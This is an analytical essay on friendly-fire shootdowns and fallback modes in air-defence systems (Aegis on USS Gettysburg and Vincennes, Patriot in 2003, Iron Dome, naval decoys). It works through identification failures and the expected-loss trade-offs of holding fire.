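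The ship's systems for telling friend from enemy were also failing. Link 16, the radio network over which ships and aircraft exchange their positions, had dropped out for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists some symptoms that sailors described to investigators: out-of-date returns, Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display, and replies that the software failed to match with radar data from other ships. Nobody had properly reported these failures up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch during the shooting did not know the IFF was not working.

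Several other things went wrong as the jets headed home. The watch changed, and the cruiser was landing its helicopter. The crew reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage until shortly before the shooting, and the Hawkeye's radar had a fault. People aboard Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so they mistook the jets for cruise missiles when the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

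Between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time, Gettysburg fired two SM-2s, the first at a Super Hornet serving as a tanker. The jet's pilot and weapons officer saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone, until the missile changed course towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. The second missile narrowly missed another Super Hornet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

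At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that the display had earlier labelled a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitors the battle for the admiral, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

Most of that delay came after the two launches, which were about a minute apart. An order within the first few seconds might have prevented the second launch. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped it. For the rest of the five minutes, the third aircraft's safety depended on the crew that had just misidentified the other two.

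Eyer describes the arrangement as command by negation, in which the air-defence captain may act on his own authority while his superiors watch and can overrule him. This made silence dangerous, because the lack of an IFF reply had already left the weapon free to fire, and the captain could then continue because no one on the carrier objected.

### Who knew what

The investigators mainly blamed Gettysburg's captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that people throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Fatigue may have contributed, since some of the cruiser's sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours, according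 to WVTF (2025).

The information existed, but the captain may not have had it. Eyer wrote before the report came out and relied on unnamed informants, but he gives a plausible account of how it could have failed to reach the captain. In his account, one operator received a valid reply from the tanker before the helicopter landing. When the radar picked up the jet again after the landing, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

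Whether the captain had time to wait also matters. Fox News put the tanker about 10 miles from the carrier when the missile hit, while a leaked account attributed to the second jet's pilot puts the aircraft 20 miles out at the first launch. A cruise missile at 300 metres a second would cover those distances in about one or two minutes. This is far less time than the SM-2's range might suggest, but it is enough to ask a question over the radio, and the group's shorter-range weapons had not yet fired. If the track had been a missile, waiting half a minute would have left the outer defence less time to stop it, but the captain still had more time than a Phalanx crew with a missile two kilometres away.

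### The second missile

The crew of the second Super Hornet turned on the afterburners and tried to outrun the missile. The pilot had considered ejecting, but waited when he saw the missile's rocket motor burn out. The missile passed one to two plane lengths behind them, shook the aircraft and exploded in the sea. A Super Hornet is about 18 metres long, so this distance is consistent with the 100 feet (about 30 metres) given in earlier reports.

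The Washington Times (2025) instead reports that the missile "deactivated before impact". If someone aboard Gettysburg switched it off, the crew had a working fallback even after launch. This is plausible because Aegis can stop some missiles in flight. In a 2017 test, an SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself after a sailor mistakenly marked its target as friendly. Shortly after the shootdown, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had turned off the second missile's guidance.

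The other evidence suggests an ordinary miss. An SM-2 normally burns its fuel early and then coasts, steering with its fins, so a burnt-out motor is not a sign of deactivation. In the leaked account, the Truman's captain ordered all ships to abort their missiles, but only after the missile had passed the jet. It would also be odd for Gettysburg to abandon the second shot deliberately and still target a third aircraft, although the published accounts do not establish which came first. Most likely the missile was slowing down while the jet was speeding up. What the crew saw can't settle the matter, because a missile that had lost its guidance signal might have looked much the same from the cockpit.

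A friendly aircraft had escaped by luck earlier in the same campaign. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly targeted an American Reaper drone, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to a Business Insider report that Ubirata Online reposted.

### Repairs

By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem existed across the fleet, not only on Gettysburg or on cruisers, and that they were still working through the backlog of software faults. They also described 15 new training initiatives. Software work had started well before the shootdown. Eckstein (2024), in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, reported that the Navy and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had already sent updates to destroyers in the Red Sea.

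Eyer says Mode 5 replies, position reports over Link 16, and electronic warfare reports were getting stuck in the cruiser's software. He writes that the Navy's engineers had known about the fault with electronic warfare reports since 2021, and that nobody had warned the ship about any of the three. If he is right, the crew also couldn't tell from an empty field on the display whether no reply had come or the computer had lost it. Repairing the software makes lost replies rarer, but does not by itself alert the next crew when replies stop getting through.

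### USS Vincennes

The worst mistaken shot by an Aegis ship happened while its IFF was working. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and its normal route to Dubai took it towards the cruiser.

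Vincennes's crew decided that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They radioed repeated warnings and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he would fire if it came within 20 nautical miles. He used some of the time that a long-range weapon gives and waited until it was about 10 miles away. He then fired two SM-2s because he believed that waiting longer would endanger his ship. Stark had been attacked only a year earlier. Rogers fired about three minutes and forty seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

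Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's statements with the data that Aegis had recorded. Sailors had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and gaining speed, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily. The aircraft was transmitting a civilian IFF code, but one operator also saw a military code. That code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment interrogating the area around the airport after the airliner had moved on.

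Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed the errors to people under the stress of combat, who had come to expect an attack and fitted new information to that expectation. He also found that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. But machine and human error are harder to separate than these findings suggest. Aegis recorded the correct altitude, but the large displays in front of the captain, who had to decide whether to fire, did not show it. Someone had to read it as a number on a small screen and compare it with earlier numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The review of the case recommended better displays.

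The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. In both this case and the Gettysburg shooting, someone in the force judged the aircraft correctly, but that did not change the decision to fire.

The captains of Gettysburg and Vincennes made different mistakes. Gettysburg's crew received no usable identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and took the silence as a sign of an enemy. A program that monitored the health of the IFF could have helped them. It would have found nothing wrong on Vincennes, whose crew received a correct reply but gave more weight to a false one.

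### What a monitor should have done

Such a program aboard Gettysburg could have checked aircraft whose identity the crew already knew, such as the ship's own helicopter. If several of them stopped giving valid replies at once, the fault would more likely be in the cruiser's equipment than in every transponder. It is harder to say what the program should have done next.

An automatic lock could have made the ship hold fire when its identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed. This would have saved the tanker, but it could have left the group exposed to cruise missiles and drones like those it had been shooting down that night. An enemy who learned of the lock could also try to disarm the ship by jamming its IFF. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down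 11 times a day on average. The article gives no source for the figure, but even a fraction of that rate would make an automatic lock unusable in a war zone.

Requiring a person's consent would have changed little. The investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, so a person had already approved them.

A warning would have corrected the watch's mistaken belief that the IFF worked. It is also cheap and leaves every weapon available. But crews get used to warnings, and they would probably switch off an alarm that sounded 11 times a day, as an operator had done with the missile alarm on Stark. A captain who saw "IFF fault" would also still not know whether to shoot at the unknown track on his screen.

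A little probability shows what the warning ought to change. Let h be the chance, before the IFF challenge, that a track is hostile, and let m be the share of friendly aircraft from which the ship gets no valid reply. If hostile missiles never reply, the chance that a silent track is hostile is

h / (h + (1 − h) · m)

Take h as 10% for illustration.

| State of the IFF | Friendly aircraft with no valid reply (m) | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
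|---|---|---|
| Working well | 2% | 85% |
| Failing half the time | 50% | 18% |
| Dead | 100% | 10% |

An aircraft's failure to reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is strong evidence that it is an enemy when the IFF system works, but no evidence when the system is dead. Gettysburg's crew read their screens as if the IFF was working when it was not working properly.

Whether an 18% chance that the track is hostile justifies a shot depends on the layer of defense. Suppose the outer missiles stop 70% of attackers, and the inner weapons together stop 70% of those that get through. Skipping the outer shot raises the chance of a hit on the ship from 9% to 30%, and skipping the inner one as well raises it to 100%. If a hit on the ship kills 37 people and shooting down a friendly jet kills two, as assumed for Phalanx, the outer shot saves lives on average only if the track has more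 than about a 20% chance of being hostile. For the inner shot, the threshold is about 7%. At 18%, with an IFF that fails half the time, the crew should therefore wait at long range and fire at short range if they still can't identify the track.

This result depends on the assumed death toll and on h. If the target might be a carrier and ten times as many people could die, the outer threshold falls below 3%, and firing early looks better even if the IFF isn't working at all. But h was probably much lower than 10% for these tracks. By the leaked account, three friendly jets were approaching the carrier five miles apart, cleared to land. If a crew who knew this had put h at 1%, a half-working IFF would leave only a 2% chance that a silent track was hostile. Knowing the return plan might have protected the tanker as much as a working IFF would have.

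The best response is therefore probably a degraded mode rather than a lock or an alarm alone. When the IFF fails, the system could relabel silent tracks as "not checked" and stop firing at them automatically at long range. It could also prompt the crew to check a second source before an outer-layer shot, such as a radio call, another ship's IFF or the aircraft's own radar emissions. The restriction would lapse as the track came within reach of the inner weapons. The delay helps only if someone uses it to identify the track, and a sea-skimming missile would leave the crew less than a minute and a half for the whole process.

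## Patriot in 2003: when the fallback setting was itself dangerous

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had units keep their launchers in standby, which prevents them from firing. According to the most detailed public account, the F/A-18's pilot was killed about ten days later because soldiers took launchers out of standby without realising that this would launch a missile.

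### Modes, launchers and tracks

A Patriot battery has a radar, a group of launchers and a control station where the crew watches tracks on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer labels each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile or some other type, based on traits such as its flight path and whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then follows an arc down to its target. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so a battery that detects one approaching is probably its target.

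These labels mattered a great deal in 2003 because Patriot units in Iraq had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. So a jet that the computer labelled as a jet was in little danger from them, even if nobody knew whose it was.

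The system has two modes, which Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes from more than 35 years' work on Army air defences as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, nothing fires until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The launchers have their own setting, so there are four combinations:

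| Mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers in ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at any qualifying track unless an operator stops it |

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where tracks are easier to confuse. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to handle every step, and in 1991 crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. He described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told him the paper had predicted everything.

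### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. As the jet began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired.

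The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. Like the crew of the Gettysburg, the Patriot crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

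The missing radios may have mattered more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

Scharre writes that the battery was working semi-automatically and that an operator approved the shot, so automatic mode does not explain this shootdown. His account fits the British one, in which the crew had about a minute to decide. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in what they believed was self-defence and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

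Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado. The board believed the computer would have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the crew could not know that, and they had good reason to take missiles seriously. According to FlightGlobal, they had shot down a real ballistic missile the day before and were watching up to 50 tracks, and the Tornado was 25 kilometres away. An anti-radiation missile flying at 700 metres a second would cover that distance in about 36 seconds.

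Another possible fallback was to switch off the radar. An anti-radiation missile that loses the signal may miss, although some types store the radar's location. But without its radar, the battery could not have detected the ballistic missiles it was there to stop.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board reports that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. The pilot could not have seen from the cockpit what setting the launchers were in. Other drivers can see when a car is parked, but a battery that is holding fire with its radar on can look as though it is about to shoot.

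### Standby and the F/A-18

According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, units put their launchers in standby but left the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before anything fired. This was an attractive fallback because crews could keep tracking and stay in standby for days.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The director's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

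There was no ballistic missile, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. Hawley believes the seeker searched for the missile and found an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. He detected the interceptor and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on the work of air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth.

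Scharre gives the same account, but he relied partly on correspondence with Hawley, so the two are not independent sources. The full reports of the Army's inquiry remain classified. Hawley is the closest public source on them because he and his colleagues worked on a separate Army study in 2004, for which they read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew about the events.

Central Command's public summary differs, at least as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to that report, two batteries and the command centre all mistook White's jet for a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The 2004 article does not mention standby. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor after launch, while a Central Command spokeswoman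 said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true if commanders rejected the recommendation.

The disagreement over the order is harder to settle, and it affects the lesson of the case. If the command centre meant to fire, only better identification could have saved White, not a safer way out of standby. If the director meant only to prepare, the design of the setting was also at fault. Both accounts could be right if the summary's writer described the order by its effect, since making launchers ready in automatic mode with a qualifying track on the screen amounts to ordering a launch. Hawley's version is more specific and explains how a precaution failed, so it is probably the better account, but it rests heavily on one expert.

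If he is right, standby itself was harmless. Automatic mode would have fired at the false track without an order if the launchers had already been in ready. Standby gave the soldiers a chance to look again, but they lost that chance because a single action both prepared the launchers and released them to fire.

Standby also hid the difference between automatic and semi-automatic mode, because launchers in standby don't fire in either. Days of holding fire would therefore not have reminded the director which mode the batteries were in. The difference appeared only when the launchers became ready, and by then a missile was on its way.

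Many factory machines avoid this problem by staying still after the emergency stop is released until someone presses a separate start button. A Patriot equivalent might require new approval for any track that was already on the screen when the launchers became ready. Crews could also switch to semi-automatic before leaving standby, but they would have to remember to do it. Either precaution takes time, and a crew normally leaves standby because it thinks a missile is coming. The Patriot launchers left standby too readily, whereas the Phalanx on USS Stark would have been too slow to leave it.

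### What holding fire cost

The Defense Science Board counted nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Crews engaged all nine, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that all nine succeeded. None of the missiles did damage or killed anyone in the coalition. They were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were fairly slow and less likely to break up in flight. But commanders feared that they carried chemical weapons and wanted to hit them at high altitude.

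A rough calculation shows how much delay a crew could afford. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees that lands at a distance R stays in the air for

t = √(2R / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 150 kilometres, the range limit that the United Nations had imposed on Iraqi missiles, this gives about 175 seconds. Within that time the radar has to find the missile, the computer has to work out where it is going, and the interceptor has to reach it. A few seconds for a crew to confirm a target could probably fit. A request to another headquarters often would not.

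Some indirect evidence suggests that standby was an acceptable risk. A military spokesperson said on 24 March that Patriots had already destroyed six missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The spokesperson also said, wrongly, that every Patriot fired had been a PAC-3, so the count should be treated with some caution. If it is right, crews stopped the other three between then and 2 April, when at least some units had their launchers in standby. It is unclear when the standby order took effect or whether it covered the batteries that fired, but no missile seems to have got through because of it.

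The restriction that followed White's death was far more severe. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Trench Art adds that commanders banned fully automatic launcher modes. Hawley thinks that requiring Air Force approval effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. Patriot crews fired no more missiles during the invasion, and luckily they had no more ballistic missiles to stop.

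That luck makes the restriction look safer than it was. It came late, when attacks were already becoming rarer, if the spokesperson's count is right. The same order in the first week, with six missiles on their way, might have led to many deaths. The comparison of expected losses made for Phalanx applies here too, except that the chance of a real attack changed within days.

### Automation, training or missing information

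Much of the argument since 2003 has been about whether to blame the software, the soldiers or the information they lacked. The numbers help to explain why trusting the software was risky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, against nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Let q be the chance that the system mistakes a friendly sortie for a missile at some point. If it recognises every real missile, the share of its missile warnings that are true is

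9 / (9 + 41,000 · q)

If q is one in 10,000, about 69% of the warnings are true. If q is one in 500, only about 10% of the warnings are true, even though the software labels 99.8% of friendly flights correctly. This calculation is simplified, because several batteries might watch the same flight, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings in the millions.

Crews had learned to act as if the warnings were nearly always true. An earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), quotes Army investigators who described a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question, and who criticised training that consisted of rote drills. But Hawley doesn't mainly blame the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom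 followed by one minute of panic," and Hawley thinks people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Contractors developed Patriot's upgrades largely without testing whether soldiers could manage them, and by the time anyone found out, it was too late to change the basic design. The IFF trouble had appeared in exercises. Testers had also seen the system mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or added it to operator training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have made much difference, because they had so little time and information to overrule the computer.

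His argument explains the origins of the faults well but seems too pessimistic about training. The British board noted that the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not focused on spotting false alarms, and that waiting would probably have prevented the shot. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley's account is right, the director needed to know only that the batteries were in automatic mode. It would be better still if the system displayed the mode prominently, or if no life depended on someone remembering it.

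Better communications would also have helped more in the Tornado case than in the F/A-18 case. The battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated and badly needed a second opinion. In the F/A-18 case, the units were in contact, and according to Central Command, each report of a missile made the others more confident. But the reports may have shared a cause. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce a false ballistic missile track. This might also reconcile Hawley's phantom missile with Central Command's misidentified jet, since the jet could have produced the phantom. If so, a second opinion from another Patriot radar was worth little, but one from a radar aircraft or a different kind of sensor might have exposed the error.

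The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing the IFF and sharing information better. The Army added satellite radios at battalion headquarters, improved the classification software and taught crews to question the system's output. These measures address most of the known causes, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script.

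### Friendly aircraft lost in 2026

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived after ejecting. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated the case as a warning about automated weapons. Later reports instead blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot.

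If those reports are right, the case is evidence about how people under attack identify aircraft, not about automatic modes. A fighter pilot can often fly closer to look or turn away, which a ground battery cannot do, though either can be dangerous if the other aircraft is hostile. The loss of three jets also counts against Scharre's argument that a person in control can stop a mistake before it is repeated, though how much depends on how quickly the shots followed one another.

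## Iron Dome and decoys: defences that need not always shoot

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, can often predict what harm will result if it doesn't fire. If a rocket is going to land in an empty field, the system lets it land. A Phalanx or Patriot crew usually can't tell beforehand what harm will result from holding fire, because that depends on what the tracked object turns out to be.

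Iron Dome is an exception to the claim that point defence never has a safe state. When it predicts that a rocket will land on open ground, the battery can hold fire instantly, and needs to do so only until the rocket lands, usually within a minute or two. If the prediction is right, the rocket does almost no harm.

### How Iron Dome decides not to fire

According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a battery has a radar, a battle-management computer, and three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, and it defends up to 150 square kilometres. The missile-defence analyst Tom Karako told Michigan Public (2024) that the designers "prioritized being choosy about the shots that they take", largely to save money.

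In outline, Iron Dome's radar measures a rocket's position many times, and a computer uses the measurements to estimate the rocket's speed and direction. Once the motor has burned out, only gravity and the air affect the rocket's path, so the computer can extend that path to the ground. Because the measurements, wind and drag are uncertain, it predicts a landing region rather than a single point. If that region overlaps an area that commanders have chosen to protect, the battery fires.

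Ignoring air resistance, the distance the rocket still has to travel over the ground is

x = vₓ · (vᵧ + √(vᵧ² + 2gh)) / g

where vₓ is its horizontal speed, vᵧ its upward speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Everything after vₓ is the time left before impact. A rocket at the top of its arc, 3,000 metres up and moving at 300 metres a second, has about 25 seconds left and will land 7.4 kilometres further on. An error of 5 metres a second in the horizontal speed shifts the predicted point by about 125 metres. The same error in the vertical speed shifts it by about 150 metres. If the two errors are independent, the typical combined error is about 200 metres.

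Now suppose that the predicted point is in a field 1,000 metres short of a town. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that everything beyond the edge of the town is built up.

| Typical error (one standard deviation) | Chance that the rocket hits the town |
|---|---|
| 200 m | Less than one in a million |
| 400 m | 0.6% |
| 1,000 m | 16% |
| 2,000 m | 31% |

If the defenders consider a hit on the town 100 times as bad as using up an interceptor, and interceptors work 90% of the time, they should fire whenever the chance of a hit is above 1 / (0.9 × 100), or about 1.1%. The chance passes that level once the typical prediction error exceeds about 440 metres. Holding fire is then too risky, even though the predicted point is still in the same field.

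Waiting usually improves the prediction of where a rocket will land, because errors in speed matter less as the remaining flight gets shorter. With ten seconds left, an error of 5 metres per second in horizontal speed shifts the predicted landing point by only 50 metres. But an interceptor needs time to reach the rocket, so the battery can't wait for a perfect prediction.

### How many rockets it lets pass, and how many it stops

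Iron Dome lets a large share of rockets land. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* gives the Israeli military's figures for fighting in August 2022, when 975 rockets from Gaza reached Israel. Iron Dome intercepted 380, while about 583 (60%) landed in open fields or the sea. In the longer 2014 war, the military counted 2,881 arriving rockets up to 4 August, and 2,187 of them (76%) landed outside populated areas without being intercepted.

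The military said it had stopped 97% of the rockets heading for populated areas in 2022. It gave a figure of about 90% during the fighting of May 2021, but Janes' *Iron Dome sustains interception rate* explains that this counts only rockets that the system fired at after judging them a threat to protected areas. A rocket that Iron Dome wrongly judged harmless would not count as a failure, so the rate does not measure how often the system was right to hold fire.

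Over the whole 2014 war, Iron Dome engaged 799 rockets and mortar shells and reportedly stopped 735, leaving 64 failures. But 116 rockets had hit populated areas by 4 August, so Iron Dome had not engaged at least 52 of them. Some of these probably fell where no battery could reach them, and Iron Dome may have wrongly predicted that others would miss populated areas. Even if it had engaged none of the 116, they would be only about 5% of the rockets it left alone, so holding fire was harmless to populated areas at least 19 times out of 20, if the military's counts are right.

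Published interception rates can also change quickly. After a barrage in 2023, The Times of Israel's *Army reportedly looking into why Iron Dome missing missiles* reported four interceptions and five hits on populated areas, a success rate of 44%. World Israel News' *IDF concerned over poor Iron Dome interception rate* gave 62.5% for a larger set of launches, then the military's revised figure of 90%, based on 24 interceptions. The military did not know where another seven projectiles had landed. If all had hit populated areas, the rate would have been about 70%.

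An older dispute is about whether the interceptors destroy warheads. The physicist Theodore Postol and the engineer Richard Lloyd separately studied videos of interceptions and argued that most interceptors approached at the wrong angle. Lloyd put the success rate at 30 to 40%, and Postol put it below 5%. Supporters of Iron Dome replied that amateur footage was too poor to judge whether interceptions had succeeded.

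Property damage gives some independent evidence of how well the interceptors work, because shelters protect people but not buildings. Israelis filed about 2.4 damage claims per arriving rocket in the Gaza war of 2008–09, before Iron Dome entered service, 2.9 in 2012 and 1.2 in 2014. The fall in 2014 is hard to explain if interceptors almost never worked, while the 2012 figure gives little support to the military's claim that it intercepted about 85% of its targets that year. The dispute is about how often interceptors succeed, which doesn't change where a rocket heading for an empty field will land.

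More recent figures are less detailed. Fabian (2026), in *IDF admits error in not notifying public ahead of major Hezbollah barrage*, reports that Hezbollah fired about 200 rockets from Lebanon on the night of 11 March 2026. The Israeli military said that the vast majority were intercepted or landed in open areas, but did not say how many of each. Two rockets hit residential areas and lightly injured two people. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the military considered the results mixed because more rockets had got through than on previous days.

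### Threats that steer

The prediction works because an unguided rocket can't steer. A missile that can accelerate sideways at twice the acceleration due to gravity can move almost a kilometre off its original path in 10 seconds, and about six kilometres in 25. The region where it might land would cover the town in the example whatever its present course.

Drones are even harder to predict, because they can circle and come back. DW's *Cheap attack drones break through Israel's Iron Dome* (2026) describes small drones that Hezbollah pilots steer by live video, which lets them choose a target in the last few seconds. One video, which experts believe is genuine, shows such a drone hitting an Iron Dome battery.

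Israel can often shoot drones down, but a better chance of hitting a drone does not make it safer to leave one alone. Israel's defence ministry claimed to have intercepted 99% of the drones that Iran launched in June 2025, according to Janes, and Israel National News' *Major upgrade boosts Iron Dome's ability to counter UAV swarms* (2026) reports improvements against drone swarms and cruise missiles.

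Long-range ballistic missiles are more predictable, but they carry much larger warheads and Israel has fewer interceptors for them. Calcalist's *Israel manages missile interception economy amid ongoing Iranian barrages* reports that within the first two days of the June 2025 war, the military became more selective about which missiles to intercept. The military's classified criteria include how densely populated the likely impact area is, how much damage the missile could do, and whether anything important to the military or the economy is nearby.

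Holding fire for this reason is rationing. The defenders may let a missile land even though they expect it to do some damage, because they expect to need the interceptor more later. In the town example, the defenders would accept a higher chance of a hit if interceptors were scarce, just as they would if each one cost more.

Israeli sources told Calcalist that the defences had stopped about 90% of Iran's ballistic missiles by the sixth day of that war. Lappin reports in *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* that the military put the figure for March 2026 at 92% of more than 400 missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025) independently estimated that Israel had probably stopped 80 to 85% of the missiles it engaged during Iran's attack of April 2024.

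Cluster warheads make it harder to let a missile land, because they scatter small bombs over a wide area. A defence analyst quoted in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* cited 30 cases of cluster warheads by 27 March 2026, compared with nine hits by single warheads. He warned that Israel had released only partial data on interceptions.

### Decoys and jamming at sea

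A ship usually can't let an anti-ship missile pass, because the missile is steering towards it. The crew can instead try to divert the missile towards something else. Overt Defense's *Behind a Tin Foil Shield* (2019) calls this "soft-kill" and lists chaff, flares, electronic signals and inflatable targets among the methods.

Many anti-ship missiles find their target with a small radar in the nose, called a seeker. A floating decoy has reflecting surfaces that return an echo like a ship's. A hovering decoy moves slowly away from the ship on a rocket motor while transmitting a strong imitation of the ship's echo, which the seeker may follow. The American destroyers that came under missile attack in the Red Sea in 2016 carried one such decoy, Nulka, according to *Modern Naval Battles* (2018). A jammer on the ship can send back false echoes with a gradually changing delay, so the seeker's estimate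 of the ship's distance becomes increasingly wrong.

Crews use chaff in two main ways. Before a missile has locked on, they can fire chaff some distance from the ship to give the missile other targets. After it has locked on, they can release chaff close to the ship, so that the seeker picks up echoes from both the ship and the chaff, then follows the chaff cloud as the wind carries it away.

Launching a decoy by mistake does far less harm than shooting by mistake. If a crew mistakes a friendly jet for a threat and fires chaff, the jet flies on, and the ship loses a cartridge and may have a cluttered radar picture for a while. In the comparison of losses made for Phalanx, the deaths from a mistake would then be close to zero, and so would the break-even probability.

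Chaff would have been useful to USS Stark because her crew could have launched it without endangering the Iraqi pilot, even while they thought he was friendly. Launching it for each of the 330 earlier flights would have used up a great deal of chaff, but the crew could have had the launchers armed.

Decoys can still cause accidents when other weapons react to them. USS Jarrett's Phalanx hit the battleship Missouri after locking on to chaff. Something similar probably happened in the Falklands War, when the carrier HMS Invincible fired six missiles that exploded near another British carrier, HMS Hermes.

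The historical record favours decoys, with some reservations. Schulte found that decoys and jamming had defeated every missile they were used against. He cites six incidents involving 27 missiles, about 30% of the 89 that missed defended ships in his count. He could confirm only one shoot-down. In one of the six incidents, in 1988, an Iranian patrol boat fired a Harpoon missile at three American warships. All three launched chaff, and the missile passed down the side of USS Wainwright.

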